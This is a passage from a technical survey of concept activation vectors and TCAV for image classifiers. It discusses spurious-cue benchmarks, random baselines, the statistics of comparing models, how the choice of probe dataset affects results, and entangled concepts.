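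Each network's reliance on a cue was verified with a "spurious score". The cue is added to images that lack it and that the network does not assign to the planted class, and the score is the share of these images that the network then assigns to that class. Networks scoring above 0.85 counted as spurious, and those scoring below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal.

When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag or the stripes, TCAV distinguished spurious networks from normal ones. It did not wrongly flag the normal networks, whereas saliency methods often highlighted a tag that the network ignored. But TCAV struggled to detect the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary concepts, which for the hand X-rays were the joints and bones that a radiologist inspects, the scores of normal and spurious networks did not differ significantly. A comparison of two models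 can therefore find similar scores on every concept tested and miss a large difference in reliance on an untested one.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who knew about the possible cues, the median rating for a spurious model was 2 with TCAV scores and 4 with no explanation. Among people who didn't know, the medians were 3 and 4 respectively, and they didn't conclusively reject the spurious models with any of the explanation methods.

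### Finer tests within one network

The pasted images in BAM can look odd, such as a backpack floating in a bamboo forest, and Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) object to them in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*. They altered properties of existing images instead. In one dataset, they gave pictures of clothes new surface textures. In another, they raised the contrast of slides of cancerous tissue, so that an Inception V3 network could use contrast to detect cancer. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed.

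This shows which images are most sensitive to contrast, and a good measure should put them in the same order. At an early layer, the derivative used in TCAV correctly ordered 45% of pairs of tissue images, no better than guessing. Pfau and colleagues' alternative, RCAV, takes a step of fixed length along the CAV and measures the change in the class's probability. It correctly ordered 92% of pairs at the same layer. RCAV's advantage was smaller at three deeper layers, where it correctly ordered 83 to 91% of pairs and the derivative 68 to 70%.

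On the clothing images, even RCAV reached only 64%. Pfau and colleagues compared each image's activation before and after the edit and found that changing the texture moved the activations of different images in different directions, which no single CAV can represent well. Two networks that depend equally on texture could therefore receive scores of different quality if one represents texture more consistently.

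The way a researcher fits the CAV also affects the score. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tests this on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds that lets researchers work out a concept's true direction for each image. The paper compares the ordinary CAV with a "pattern" direction that follows how activations change when the concept is present. In two convolutional networks, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, TCAV showed the concept's full influence with the pattern direction but understated it with the ordinary CAV. If the size of this error varies between architectures, two networks that depend equally on a concept will receive different scores.

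### Other benchmarks

Researchers have continued to build tests with known answers. Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a synthetic dataset in which they control how concepts occur together. Others have planted a pink square in training images to test methods that match discovered concepts between models. *Best of both worlds* (2021) reuses the BAM models and Goyal and colleagues' synthetic data.

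Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, benchmark concept bottleneck models, which compute class scores from a layer of named concepts. They check whether the concepts with the most weight are present in the image and correctly located, and find that often they are not. This can expose a mislabelled concept, but it doesn't measure how the prediction would change if the concept were removed.

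*CBX-Bench* (2026) uses multimodal language models to rate such explanations from 1 to 9. The rater sees the image, the true and predicted classes, and the five most active concepts with their weights. The prompt defines faithfulness, one of the criteria, as whether the weights are plausible for telling the classes apart. An explanation that lists the parts of a bird could therefore earn a high rating even if the classifier relies on the background.

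## Random baselines and the statistics of a difference between models

When Yang and Kim scored the networks in BAM, they used only the layers whose scores passed a significance test. A test like this is necessary because a linear classifier returns a direction for any two sets of images, even if no concept separates them. A set of 100 images gives 100 points, while a flattened convolutional layer can have more than 100,000 dimensions. With so many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the points, however they are split into two groups. Training a classifier to separate 50 random photographs from 50 others therefore yields a CAV with perfect training accuracy.

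A random CAV also has a TCAV score, which may be far from 0.5. If the gradients for the class's images point in similar directions, moving activations in a random direction will tend to raise the logit for nearly all the images or hardly any. With a linear head, the score is always 0 or 1. A single high score is therefore poor evidence that a concept matters.

### Testing against 0.5

Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, keeping the concept images and drawing new random images each time. They then run a two-sided t-test on the scores. If R runs have mean score m and standard deviation s, the statistic is

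t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √R)

The denominator of the t-statistic is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed mean and the mean of infinitely many runs. The procedure discards a concept unless the test rejects a mean of 0.5. It also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the divisor is two, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

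In GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one middle layer. The test removed it, and among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept.

A statistically significant effect may still be very small. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.0067, so a mean score of 0.516 is significantly above 0.5.

### Testing against random CAVs

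Nicolson and colleagues compare concept scores with the scores of random CAVs. They usually fit 30 CAVs for a concept, each with a different random set, and fit each random CAV to a pair of random sets. They then compare the two mean scores using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, with a significance threshold of 0.01. They call the mean score of the random CAVs "the null" and report that it is often very close to 0.5.

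If two random batches have the same size and come from the same pool, their TCAV scores average 0.5 over the two possible orders. Swapping the batches reverses the CAV and the sign of every derivative, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.3.

The average score of random CAVs can still differ from 0.5. A derivative of exactly zero doesn't count as positive in either order, so if 10% of a class's images have a gradient of zero, the average is 0.45. The average score of a few random CAVs is also noisy. If each scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, the mean of 30 independent scores has a standard error of 0.09, so a null of 0.4 or 0.6 would not be unusual. Pairs that share a random batch aren't independent, which can increase the noise.

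The symmetry also fails if the concept images and random images come from different pools. Suppose the concept images are close-ups from a texture collection and the random images are ordinary photographs. Every CAV will then partly separate close-ups from ordinary photographs. A fairer baseline would be a CAV that separates random close-ups from random ordinary photographs, and its score would depend on how the model's class logit responds to close-ups.

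The random baseline can differ between models. If it is 0.70 in model A and 0.50 in model B, concept scores of 0.72 and 0.64 exceed their baselines by 0.02 and 0.14. The concept itself therefore has a larger effect in model B, even though model A has the higher score. A comparison of models should report each model's baseline, computed from the same images.

### How fast a CAV settles

Wenkmann and Garreau, in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, work out how much a CAV changes from one batch of random images to the next. They keep the n concept images fixed and let the number of random images, N, grow without limit. This reflects common practice, because labelled concept images are scarce and random ones are easy to get. Their main theorem concerns logistic regression with a penalty on large weights and has four assumptions.

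- The random activations surround the average concept activation, so that some share of them lies beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's constant term α falls as N grows, so that N times e^α approaches a finite number. This compensates for the growing imbalance between the two groups.
- The fitted weight vector β approaches a fixed vector β∞.
- Very large activations are rare enough for certain averages to be finite. Bounded activations satisfy this condition.

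Under these assumptions, √N (β − β∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero as N, the number of random images, grows. If the weights also have no rare, extreme values that dominate the average, the CAV's variance, summed over its entries, falls in proportion to 1/N. Convergence already follows from the third assumption, and the theorem adds its rate. The variance of each image's derivative falls at the same rate because the derivative is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries.

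The result is easiest to see when the CAV is the difference between the average concept activation and the average random activation. The concept average is fixed, so all the variance comes from the random average, and the variance of an average of N independent samples is proportional to 1/N.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the theory on ResNet-50 with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". They varied N from 10 to 300 and fitted 50 CAVs at each value, using random images from a pool of 1,000. They repeated the experiment ten times. They report similar behaviour in GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3, a vision transformer and CLIP, and in models for text and tabular data.

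They summarised the variance with curves of the form a/N + b. The table gives the values of their curves for the second of ResNet-50's four stages. A variance exactly proportional to 1/N would fall by a factor of 30 between the two columns.

| How the CAV is fitted | Curve | N = 10 | N = 300 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
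| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.0106 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21 |

Only the difference of means comes close to the theoretical rate over this range. For the support vector machine, which the original TCAV code uses by default, the constant accounts for nearly all of the variance at N = 300. The theorem describes the limit of large N, so the curves don't contradict it, but a researcher with a few hundred random images can't assume that rate. The constants also vary with the layer, the normalisation of activations and the strength of the penalty, so two models' CAVs may differ in precision even with the same number of images.

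### Why the scores can stay noisy

A more stable CAV doesn't always give a more stable TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most settings the variance of the scores stayed roughly constant or levelled off as N grew. They attribute this to images whose derivatives are close enough to zero to change sign between refits.

Schnoor and colleagues analyse the effect of counting signs with a simple model. For one image, let the derivative have a normal distribution over refits, with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√N. The probability that it is positive is

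p = Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sign counts as 1 or 0, so its variance is p(1 − p). If μ is zero, p is 0.5 for every N and the variance stays at 0.25, the largest possible value for a score between 0 and 1. The derivative itself shrinks towards zero, but its sign remains a coin toss.

If μ isn't zero, the variance approaches zero as N grows. With μ/σ = 0.1, it is 0.21 at N = 25 and 0.02 at N = 400. Since few images in a trained network are likely to have a mean derivative of exactly zero, many plateaus may be slow declines that would continue at larger N than researchers use.

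### One large batch or many small ones

For a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means and one batch that is as large as possible. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the random images among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores. If the variance of a single score hardly depends on N, averaging over s independent runs divides that variance by s. When they split a total of 2,000 random images among more runs, the variance of the average fell.

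Schnoor and colleagues dispute this. Smaller batches give noisier CAVs, which pull the expected score towards 0.5. For an image with μ/σ = 0.1 and a budget of 400 samples, one CAV that uses all the samples gives a positive sign with probability 0.98. With 16 CAVs of 25 samples each, the expected score is only 0.69. Splitting reduces the variance from 0.022 to 0.013, but the true sign is positive, so the correct score is 1. The mean squared error, which includes both the variance and the distance from the correct score, rises from 0.02 to 0.11.

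They recommend spending the whole budget on one CAV and using their smooth score, which for a class with M images is

score = (1/M) Σ Φ(κ S(xᵢ)/τᵢ)

where τᵢ is the standard deviation of the derivative S(xᵢ) over refits and κ controls how sharply the score responds. With κ = 1, each term is the probability that the true derivative is positive, if all values were equally plausible beforehand. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average over s runs, and its variance is no larger. For a neutral image the variance is about a third smaller.

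Neither choice makes the noise of a neutral image disappear as N grows. Dividing by τᵢ magnifies the derivative as fast as the derivative shrinks, so with κ = 1 the term for such an image is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Whatever the number of images, its variance is 1/12 (about 0.083), a third of the variance under TCAV.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on bird photographs, using a fixed ResNet-18 encoder with a nonlinear head. They trained three heads from different seeds, examined ten attributes and ten classes, and redrew the CAV 250 times at each of three sample sizes from 40 to 400 images. TCAV was the most variable method, and the smooth version of the multi-run score matched the average over five runs with less variance. The smooth scores ranked the concepts almost exactly as the originals did, so their main benefit was a better account of uncertainty.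 The variance of the class scores fell with N for every method, including TCAV, though more slowly than 1/N, so the coin-toss result for neutral images doesn't imply that a whole class's score stays unstable.

### A worked comparison of two models

Suppose models A and B have mean TCAV scores of 0.72 and 0.64 for the same concept and class, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 over refits in both. With R independent runs for each model, the statistic for the difference is

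t = (0.72 − 0.64) / (0.15 × √(2/R))

| Runs per model | Standard error of the difference | t |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.047 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 0.0095 | 8.4 |

The difference isn't significant at the 0.05 level with 20 runs but is highly significant with 500. Both rows use the same models, concept images and class images, so the extra runs only make the estimate of the average over random batches more precise. With enough runs, any nonzero difference becomes significant.

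Even that precision may be overstated, because the test treats runs as independent when their random images overlap. Five hundred runs with 50 random images each would need 25,000 different images to avoid overlap. If the pool has only 1,000, each image appears in about 25 runs.

Testing each model against 0.5 doesn't show whether the models differ either. With 20 runs and the same standard deviation, a mean of 0.59 passes the test at 0.025 and a mean of 0.55 fails, but t for the difference between them is only 0.8. If both models score 1 in every run, as can happen with linear heads, both standard deviations are zero and t is undefined.

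A real difference in average scores may also reflect the precision of the CAVs rather than the models' sensitivity. Suppose every image of the class has a positive mean derivative in both models, with μ/σ = 0.1 in model A and 0.05 in model B. With 100 random images per run, the expected scores are 0.84 and 0.69. More runs would not shrink this gap, but more random images per run would move both scores towards 1. Repeating the comparison with more images per run is therefore a useful check.

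### What to resample

A test covers only the sources of variation that change between its runs. For a difference between models there are four to consider.

- Random images. Both models should receive the same batches, so that the test can use the difference in scores for each batch. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across batches, t for 20 runs rises from 1.7 to 2.4.
- Concept images. For a difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues show that the CAV's variance is the sum of one part that shrinks with the number of random images and another that shrinks with the number of concept images. If both groups are equally spread out, going from 50 to 5,000 random images only halves the variance when there are 50 concept images.
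- Class images. A score of 0.72 from 50 zebra photographs has a standard error of about 0.06 as an estimate for zebra photographs in general. Both models should be scored on the same photographs here too.
- Training seeds. A claim about two particular networks doesn't need new seeds, but a claim about two architectures or training methods does. Five hundred CAVs from one network still describe one network. In Rahman and colleagues' melanoma classifiers, TCAV rankings agreed poorly even between seeds.

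The bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of concept and class images. In each round, the researcher resamples both sets with replacement, draws new random batches, repeats the calculation for both models and records the difference in their mean scores. The middle 95% of these differences gives an approximate confidence interval. The interval reflects variation among images like those collected, but not how the difference might change with a different kind of concept image.

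A comparison of training methods should count each trained network as one observation. If five networks per method have average scores of 0.72 and 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between seeds, t is 1.6, below the usual significance threshold of 2.3 for ten networks. Training more CAVs on the same networks would barely change the result.

### Many concepts, classes, layers and models

A study of 20 concepts, 10 classes, 4 layers and 2 models involves 1,600 tests against a baseline. If none of the effects were real, about 40 tests would still pass at the 0.025 threshold from Kim and colleagues' correction, and about 16 at Nicolson and colleagues' threshold of 0.01. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,600 tests would lower the threshold to 0.00003. Comparing the two models directly takes 800 tests, and comparing five models takes 8,000 because they form ten pairs. The count should include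 every layer and concept the researcher tried, even those left out of the final results.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding, which may be too strict for an exploratory study. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × its rank / M, and reports every finding up to and including that one. Its guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways, but scores from neighbouring layers may not meet either condition.

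Neither correction can fix a p-value that leaves out the main source of variation. The difference with t = 8.4 would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 8,000 tests, even if its sign reversed with a new set of concept images.

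## How the choice of concept images changes the result

A researcher fits a CAV for "sofa" using photographs with and without sofas, and two reasonable choices of photographs can produce almost unrelated CAVs for the same network. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories. They explained the network with two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), which both have labels for objects and their parts.

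### Nearly orthogonal CAVs for the same concept

Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted CAVs for 32 concepts at the layer before the network's linear head. They evaluated each CAV by its AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it (50% is chance). The table gives the AUC for six of the concepts and the mean for all 32.

| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine of the two CAVs |
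|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.267 |
| Person | 92.2% | 92.1% | 0.253 |
| Tree | 96.8% | 89.2% | 0.172 |
| Road | 98.0% | 91.8% | 0.041 |
| Sofa | 95.9% | 91.2% | −0.009 |
| Rock | 92.6% | 82.8% | −0.024 |
| Mean of 32 | 92.0% | 88.1% | 0.087 |

The average cosine is 0.078 in the paper's text but 0.087 in its table. The 32 listed values have a mean of 0.087 and a median of 0.078, so the text probably reports the median. Either way, the two CAVs for a typical concept are about 85 degrees apart. Random directions in a layer of this size (512 numbers) typically have cosines within about 0.04 of zero, so the two CAVs are more similar than random directions would be, but only weakly similar.

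Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different contents cause the disagreement. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, although the figures for chairs are closer, at 13.5% and 16.7%. They don't report how similar CAVs fitted to separate halves of ADE20k would be, so some of the disagreement could come from the fitting. They also don't report whether the ADE20k CAV for "sofa" recognises the sofas in Pascal. The result shows that different directions can reach a high AUC for the same concept, but this isn't evidence enough that the network has two separate representations of a sofa.

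### Explaining a hockey arena

A second method in the same study fits a regression that predicts the network's output for an image from the image's concept labels, without using CAVs. A penalty keeps the number of concepts small. For the class "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", only the Pascal list included dog. The study also used Network Dissection to label individual neurons, and about half received very different labels from the two datasets.

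The network was the same in every case, so these differences come from the images. A regression can only use concepts labelled in the probe dataset. If few of the pictures show an ice rink, the regression has to account for the "hockey arena" output with whatever other labelled concepts accompany it. The Pascal result is therefore poor evidence that the network uses roads to recognise hockey arenas. The ADE20k result is more plausible, but it is also a correlation between labels and outputs, so it doesn't establish that removing the grandstand would change the prediction.

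### How two directions can separate one concept

Two perpendicular directions can both separate a concept if the concept changes the activations in more than one way. Ramaswamy and colleagues noticed that ADE20k's bedroom pictures show whole rooms, while Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to lamps and curtains and one that responds to bedding. The average activation is higher for images with a bed than for images without one, by (5, 0.2) in ADE20k and by (0.2, 5) in Pascal. If activations otherwise vary by about 1, each difference separates the bed images in its own dataset from the rest almost perfectly, but the two differences are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08.

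If the class "living room" has head weights (2, −1), lamps and curtains raise its logit and bedding lowers it. The derivative of the logit is about 1.96 along the ADE20k CAV and −0.92 along the Pascal CAV, so the TCAV score for "bed" is 1 with ADE20k and 0 with Pascal. For the class "bedroom", with weights (2, 1), both scores are 1. Scores from nearly orthogonal CAVs can therefore agree or disagree, depending on the class. If a class's weights were unrelated in direction to two CAVs 85 degrees apart, the scores would disagree 47% of the time. Real weights are related to many concepts, so the actual rate may be quite different. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared only the directions of the CAVs.

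The CAVs can also diverge when the concept has the same effect in both datasets, because a linear classifier gives little weight to a neuron that varies widely for other reasons. Suppose beds raise both neurons by 1 in both datasets, but the variances of the neurons are 0.1 and 10 in one dataset and 10 and 0.1 in the other. If the neurons vary independently, the best linear classifier divides each shift by the variance, which gives CAVs along (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), with a cosine of 0.02. The difference of means would be (1, 1) in both datasets, so fitting the CAV both ways helps to distinguish this case from one where the concept's effect differs.

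### What else the images teach

Photographs of an object usually show its surroundings too. Nicolson and colleagues noticed that many pictures of hedges in their probe dataset also contained a path or a road. Pfau and colleagues point out that a researcher can represent a colour with plain patches or coloured objects. They recommend the set for which random baselines vary least, since this makes a real effect easier to detect. But a stable baseline doesn't show that the images represent the intended concept, and the most stable set for one model may not be the most stable for another.

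High classifier accuracy does not guarantee that a CAV represents its concept either. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained a classifier for each of 148 concepts on ResNet-50 activations, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then collected images that the classifier wrongly identified as containing the concept, and trained a second classifier to recognise them. Although its training images did not contain the concept, the second classifier detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first. The mean cosine similarity between the two CAVs was 0.62.

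In another test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random picture that didn't contain the concept. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the fall may be because the composite images look odd. Still, both results suggest that a CAV for "car" partly represents roads and vegetation, and that using images of cars in showrooms would produce a different CAV.

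### From directions to importance scores

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, used the same kind of scene classifier and the same two datasets, but compared the importance of concepts. For each of 50 scenes, they ranked about 730 concepts and divided each rank by the number of concepts, so a concept that falls from the top of the list to the middle moves by 0.5. They then averaged how far the concepts that mattered moved between ADE20k and Pascal.

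| Method | Average movement |
|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.41 |
| Regression on human concept labels | 0.41 |
| Two methods using CLIP's text encoder | 0.32 and 0.33 |
| U-ACE | 0.19 |

Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33 on average over all concepts, and by about 0.5 for concepts at the top of one list, so 0.41 is no sign of agreement. The TCAV figure needs some caution because Piratla and colleagues used the last layer before the logits, where a single CAV always scores 0 or 1, and broke ties alphabetically. The second row is more informative because that method uses human labels rather than CAVs, which can be noisy. Its rankings changed just as much, which suggests that much of the change comes from which concepts occur together in the images.

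U-ACE estimates how uncertain each concept's activations are and gives uncertain concepts less weight, so a concept that is rare in the probe dataset receives an importance score near zero. This makes the rankings more stable, but a score near zero could mean either that the network ignores the concept or that the probe dataset has too few pictures of it. When two models' scores differ, researchers need to determine which explanation applies.

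### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Saying that "the network recognises bathrooms by their toilets" seems to assume that toilets are easier to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for concepts on features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They scored concepts and classes by normalised average precision, which measures how highly the right images are ranked, adjusted for how common they are. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden (the larger collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal) and 37.5% for the Places365 classes. For a bird dataset, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

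They also looked at ten random scenes and the five most important concepts for each, according to a method that breaks a class's weights into concept directions. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

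Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a correct explanation can only use concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That seems too strict. Three independent cues that are each right 70% of the time are right 78% of the time by majority vote, so a class can be easier to recognise than any single cue for it. The comparison is also uneven, because the scene classifier's whole network was trained to recognise scenes, while the concept classifiers used fixed features and sometimes had little more than ten positive examples. The finding does show that many of the CAVs in such explanations are poor detectors of the concepts they are named after, but it doesn't show that the network ignores toilets.

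A concept can also be easier to learn in one model than in another. If the CAV for "shower" has an AUC of 95% in model A and 70% in model B, a lower importance score in B may only reflect the worse CAV. A comparison should therefore report each CAV's accuracy on held-out images next to its importance score.

### How many concepts people can use

In the third part of their study, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning, and asked them to guess which of four scenes the network had predicted. Three groups saw explanations made of 8, 16 or 32 weighted concepts and ticked the concepts they could find in the picture. A fourth group saw example images for each scene instead.

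| Explanation | Concepts found, of those present | Median time per image | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column is the accuracy of the class that scored highest given the concepts participants had ticked. This accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and the standard deviations were above 20 points. The advice to use at most 32 concepts rests more on what people said they wanted. 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64, though no group worked with 64. The limit applies to how many concepts to show people and has no bearing on how many the network uses. A researcher comparing two models can test hundreds of concepts and show readers the few that differ most, provided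 the statistics account for all the tests.

### Concepts from text and generated images

Text-based methods define a concept by its name, so they don't need labelled pictures of it. The ones that Piratla and colleagues tested start from CLIP's text vector for a word such as "water" and compute its similarity to CLIP's vector for every probe image. One of them then looks for a direction in the model being explained whose dot products with that model's activations reproduce those similarities. The direction still depends on the probe images, and the importance rankings still changed by 0.32 or 0.33 between ADE20k and Pascal.

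Text concepts can still help find unexpected cues. Piratla and colleagues took 40 ImageNet classes with a known incidental cue, such as a door for "doormat", and searched a list of 2,020 words. U-ACE ranked the known cue among its top 50 words for 36 of the classes. The two other text-based methods did so for 31 and 29, but they also returned many irrelevant words. Text concepts have a drawback when comparing a supervised model with CLIP, because their directions are defined in CLIP's space and have to be translated into the supervised model's. A weak result for the supervised model may therefore come from a poor translation.

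Another option is to generate the concept images. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) made 200 images of each of 41 concepts with each of three generators and compared them with real photographs in four convolutional networks. The mean cosine between CAVs from real and generated images was 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator. These values overstate the agreement, because both CAVs are computed by subtracting the average of the same negative images. If the averages of the real, generated and negative images were all equally far apart, the cosine would be 0.5.

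The choice of generator also mattered. For "chequered", the cosine was 0.22 with Flux and 0.66 with Stable Diffusion. Generated images were also less varied, since CAVs from two subsets of them resembled each other more than CAVs from equally large subsets of real photographs. Replacing real images with generated ones changed a concept's attribution score by about 0.04 on average. The score based on real concept images fell by less, 0.031 on average, when Astolfi and colleagues used an image editor to remove the concept from the class images. Generated images are therefore best treated as another probe dataset, whose results may differ from those of photographs.

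### Choosing images for a comparison

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using probe images that resemble the model's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the scene classifier's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained classifier matched 75.7% of them on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. Pascal has only about half as many images, so the gap may partly reflect the smaller sample.

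This advice is hard to follow when comparing two models trained on different data. ImageNet's photographs mostly centre on one object, while CLIP was trained on web images of all kinds, so no probe dataset can closely resemble both.

Giving each model its own matched set follows the advice but makes the comparison invalid. In the ResNet-18 results, two datasets produced almost orthogonal CAVs for the same network. A researcher who measured model A with ADE20k and model B with Pascal could therefore find just as large a difference even if the two models were identical.

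Using the same concept images for both models avoids this problem, but those images may suit one model better, and the result may not hold for other images. ImageNet photographs, for example, resemble the supervised model's training data and may be less typical of CLIP's.

It is better to measure both models on the same several sets of concept images and report how well the results agree. Suppose the scores for the concept "water" and the class "duck" are as follows.

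| Probe dataset | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object photographs | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Scene photographs | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Generated images | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

With 500 random batches per dataset, each of these differences could be highly significant. But if the claim is about "water" in general, each dataset counts as one observation. The mean difference is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08, so t is 1.3, far below the significance threshold of 4.3 for three observations. The table supports the narrower claim that model A is more often sensitive to water as it appears in photographs. If the models will be used on a known kind of image, such as pictures from wildlife cameras, a concept set drawn from those images should count most, regardless of what either model was trained on.

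## Correlated concepts and what a positive score then means

If most of the red objects in a dataset are triangles, a CAV for "red" may also respond to triangles. A class that depends on triangles can then get a high TCAV score for "red" even if colour makes no difference to it. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. By their definition, the CAV v₁ for concept 1 is entangled with concept 2 if

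a⁺ · v₁ > a⁻ · v₁

for every activation a⁺ of a probe image with concept 2 and every activation a⁻ of a probe image without it. This is a strict condition, since a single exception breaks it, and many CAVs would fail it even for their own concept. In their experiments, Nicolson and colleagues therefore use a graded measure, the average cosine similarity between the CAVs for the two concepts.

### Red triangles

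Each image in the synthetic Elements dataset contains four objects. In the simple version, each object has one of three colours, one of four shapes and one of three textures. Every combination of two or three properties, such as "striped triangles", is a class, so an image usually belongs to several classes. Nicolson and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of the dataset.

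| Version | Link between red and triangle | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | All combinations are equally likely | No positive association |
| Partly linked | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have any colour | Small and positive |
| Always together | Every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red | Close to that between two CAVs for the same concept |

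In the independent version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles", as they should. In the partly linked version, "red" also scored high. Yet 2,374 of the 5,000 test images contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of them correctly. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red for this class and that the high score comes from the association between the CAVs.

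The accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red to recognise a striped triangle, but red may still affect its output. In this version, every red striped object is a triangle, so a network could use red as extra evidence without making any mistakes. Showing the network a red striped square, which never occurs in its training data, would be a more direct test.

The entanglement may also come partly from the probe images. For each concept, Nicolson and colleagues generate images in which all four objects have that property, using only combinations that occur in the dataset. In the partly linked version, every image for "red" therefore contains four red triangles. A CAV fitted to these images would include shape even in a network that represents colour and shape separately.

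### Why exclusive concepts get opposed vectors

CAVs for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had negative cosine similarities. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the network encoding that the presence of red makes blue and green less likely, since an object has only one colour. The CAV for "red" then also means "not blue" and "not green".

The choice of probe images can produce the same pattern without any such representation. Suppose three neurons count the red, green and blue objects in an image. The images for "red" produce the activation (4, 0, 0), while random images average (4/3, 4/3, 4/3). The difference points along (2, −1, −1), and the corresponding vector for "blue" points along (−1, −1, 2). Their cosine is −0.5, even though each colour has its own neuron.

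A class that depends only on the blue neuron therefore has a negative derivative along the CAV for "red", so its TCAV score for "red" is 0, even though adding a red object without changing the blue ones would not change the logit.

### Melanoma concepts with plausible scores

Nicolson and colleagues also looked for entanglement in a ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned to detect melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. It reached an AUC of 0.91 on validation images. They took 12 clinical concepts from a dataset labelled by experts and added three possible confounders (rulers, dark corners and dark borders), which they labelled by hand. They fitted the CAVs with 70 images per concept.

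| Concepts | Negative images | Accuracy of the CAV's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Random | 50–65% |
| Clinical | Labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
| Confounders | Random | 80–90% |

With random negative images, some of the clinical CAVs were no more accurate than chance. Many of the clinical TCAV scores were still consistent across layers and similar with either set of negatives. Atypical or irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, while the confounders' scores were often not significant. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the network relies on the same features as a dermatologist.

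However, when the "absent" images were used as negatives, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this is because the two concepts share their negative images, so both CAVs partly represent the presence of vascular structures. The pattern disappeared with random negatives, but those CAVs were too inaccurate to use.

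They conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs can produce meaningful TCAV scores. They consider the confounder CAVs suitable, but find only weak evidence that the network is sensitive to dark corners and inconclusive results for rulers. They recommend checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities before interpreting any scores.

### Holding the other concept constant

One remedy is to choose negative images that share the unwanted concept. Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs can be trained this way. For example, comparing irregular vascular structures directly with regular ones cancels what both have in common, including the presence of vessels. In the partly linked version of Elements, a researcher could compare red triangles with blue and green triangles to keep shape out of the CAV for "red". If red and triangle always occur together, the researcher would have to make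 new images of a kind that the network has never seen.

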